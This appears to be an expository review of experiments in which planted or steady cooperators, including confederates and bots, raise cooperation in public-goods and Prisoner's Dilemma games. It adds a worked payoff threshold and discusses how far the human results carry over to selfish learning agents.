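Weber and Murnighan studied smaller groups in *Suckers or Saviors?* (2008). In each round, four people each received 60 units and could either keep them or put them all into a group account. Each contribution paid 40 units to every member, so contributing cost a person 20 units whatever the others did. In two experiments of 20 rounds, one of the four was a confederate of the experimenters who contributed every time, so the seeded share was 25%. The others could see what each numbered player had done.

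Weber and Murnighan report that the other members contributed much more often in groups with a confederate, but their comparison leaves out some cooperative control groups. In one experiment, they excluded a control group in which a member contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. In the other, they put five of the nine control groups into a separate category because at least one member contributed in every round. The groups with a confederate may also have had other members like this, so it is fairer to compare them with all the control groups. The table gives the average number of contributions per person in the last 16 rounds, and the last column is calculated from the published averages.

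| Experiment | Groups with a confederate | Control groups as published | All control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 48 students | 9.5 | 7.0 | About 8.3 |
| Second, 69 students | 11.1 | 4.0 | About 9 |

The confederate still seems to have raised contributions, but by one or two rounds out of 16 instead of up to seven. In the second experiment, people contributed in more rounds when they believed the confederate was a PhD student (12.3) than when they believed the confederate was a part-time secretary (9.7).

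People in groups with a steady contributor were more likely to say that contributing felt right or smart. Weber and Murnighan take this as evidence that the contributor changed the group's norms, but they asked only after the game, so people may have been justifying what they had already done.

Weber and Murnighan also looked at data from an earlier experiment with real steady contributors instead of confederates. These people earned $7.45 on average, less than the $8.08 earned by the other members of their groups but more than the $5.93 earned by people in groups without a steady contributor. The steady contributors may not have caused their groups' success, since people may find it easier to keep contributing in a group that is already cooperating.

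Results for pairs have been less encouraging. Weber and Murnighan cite experiments from the 1960s in which people exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally. In one, people cooperated at first but tended to stop once they realised their partner would never retaliate.

### Steady cooperators over 20 days

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people over 20 weekdays. Each person played up to 400 ten-round games, each with a new, anonymous partner. The payoffs per round were R = 5, S = 1, T = 7 and P = 3.

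A selfish player has reason to defect in the tenth and last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. If both players expect this, they have reason to defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. In the first week, people started to defect earlier and earlier in the game, but then this stopped. From the seventh day on, those who planned to defect first did so in about round 8 on average. Over the whole experiment, more than 84% of moves were cooperative.

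Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 people, almost 40% of the total, who never planned to defect first but stopped cooperating if their partner defected. The other 58 cooperated for most of each game and defected near the end. One of the 36 steady cooperators would earn 50 points from a game if both players cooperated throughout, but 44 if the partner defected in round 9. From the second day on, the steady cooperators earned significantly less than the others.

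Mao and colleagues simulated 100 agents to find out how many steady cooperators are needed. Some agents always followed the steady strategy, and the rest learned which strategy scored highest against the opponents they had met. When steady cooperators made up less than about 10% of the group, the learners ended up defecting from the first round. Above that share, the learners cooperated for part of the game, and for longer as the share increased.

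The payoffs explain the 10%. Suppose that all the learners defect from the start, and one of them considers cooperating until the last round unless its partner defects. Against a steady cooperator, it would earn 52 points instead of 34. Against another learner, it would earn 28 instead of 30. If a is the share of steady cooperators, the change is worthwhile when

18a > 2(1 − a)

which means that a must be above 10%. The learners are in a stag hunt between whole strategies, and the steady cooperators supply enough reliable partners to tip it. With the same payoffs and H rounds per game, the required share is 1/H, so it would be 20% for five rounds and 2% for 50.

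Mao and colleagues did not test this threshold on people, because they never varied the number of steady cooperators. They also point out that participants could have guessed they would meet the same partners again, which may have encouraged cooperation.

### Bots among people

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added bots to networks of 16 people. In each of 30 rounds, people either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or paid nothing. After each round, some of them could form or break a tie with another person.

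In the main experiment, each person started with one bot and about four people as neighbours. Cooperation still declined when the bots only cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Other bots always cooperated and also offered people extra chances to change their ties. The table gives averages over eight groups per condition.

| Bots | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
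|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% |
| Offer random changes of ties | 67% | 68% |
| Offer new ties with cooperators | 70% | 32% |
| Offer to cut ties with defectors | 60% | 79% |

The bots in the last three rows all cooperated in every round, so their cooperation can't explain the differences. Random offers were enough to prevent a decline in cooperation. Offering everyone ties with cooperators backfired, because defectors could use these offers to find more people to exploit. When bots helped people leave defectors, cooperators formed clusters and eventually earned more than defectors.

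A single bot, which made up about 6% of the players and had five neighbours, also raised cooperation. It left defectors and sought out cooperators. It then offered its cooperating neighbours a chance to cut their ties with defectors. Once they had no defecting neighbours left, it offered them a chance to meet other cooperators.

Suri and Watts had found that one unconditional cooperator among five neighbours raised contributions. This may be compatible with Shirado and Christakis's result, since an unconditional cooperator could raise average contributions without stopping their decline. The games also differed, as Suri and Watts let people contribute any amount for ten rounds in a fixed network, while Shirado and Christakis gave them an all-or-nothing choice for 30 rounds in a changing network.

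More recent experiments have also found that a bot's cooperation can have little effect. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports on public-goods groups that each included a bot, which contributed unconditionally, conditionally or not at all. In all three cases, people gave 40–50 tokens at first and around 30–40 ten rounds later. Contributions were only slightly higher in groups with the unconditional contributor. People received only anonymous feedback about the whole group, so they may not have noticed that one member was especially generous. In Weber and Murnighan's experiments with confederates, by contrast, people could follow each player's record.

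Telling people that the bot was an AI lowered their contributions by only a few tokens in that experiment, and Shirado and Christakis found that their tie-cutting bots still worked when people knew they were bots. The label matters more in other settings. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 people in total. People who were told their partner was a bot cooperated less with it and then with a new human partner. They also cooperated more with the new partner after playing with a tit-for-tat bot, and less after playing with an uncooperative one.

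The effect of the label can vary by country. In the one-off games described in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both.

### What selfish learners lack

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes people as tending to cooperate conditionally in repeated interactions, responding to whether others cooperate. A planted cooperator can therefore be effective even when following its example costs money. This tendency raised contributions in the public-goods games of Suri and Watts and of Weber and Murnighan, where a selfish learner would give nothing, so those experiments provide no threshold for selfish learners.

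People also start from a more favourable position than untrained agents, which usually act at random. On the first day of Mao and colleagues' experiment, more than 80% of people began by cooperating, and many already knew to stop if their partner defected. The 10% threshold comes from self-interested learning, so it is more relevant to selfish learners than the other human results. But the simulated learners chose among ready-made strategies that all punished defection. An agent that must discover such a strategy by trial and error may learn to defect first.

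In a human group, the seeded share doesn't count everyone who is inclined to cooperate, because some of the existing members already are. In the data Weber and Murnighan analysed, nearly 9% of people contributed in every round without being told to. Adding one confederate to three such people is very different from adding one to three selfish people, although the seeded share is 25% in both cases. People who cooperate steadily also have different motives. When Mao and colleagues asked their steady cooperators for reasons, some mentioned their partner's welfare, some fairness or guilt, and some their own long-term interest.

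Short experiments can also exaggerate how many steady cooperators there are. More than 40% of Mao and colleagues' players looked like steady cooperators at first, but some gave up after several days of meeting partners who defected near the end. A reinforcement learner usually trains for much longer, so it has more time to learn to exploit cooperators.

Even among people, results from one design may not hold in another. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 7,100 people in 360 versions of a public-goods game in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. The effect of letting people punish one another varied with features such as the number of rounds, and the influence of the number of rounds depended on whether people could communicate. No one seems to have tested planted cooperators across a similar range of games.
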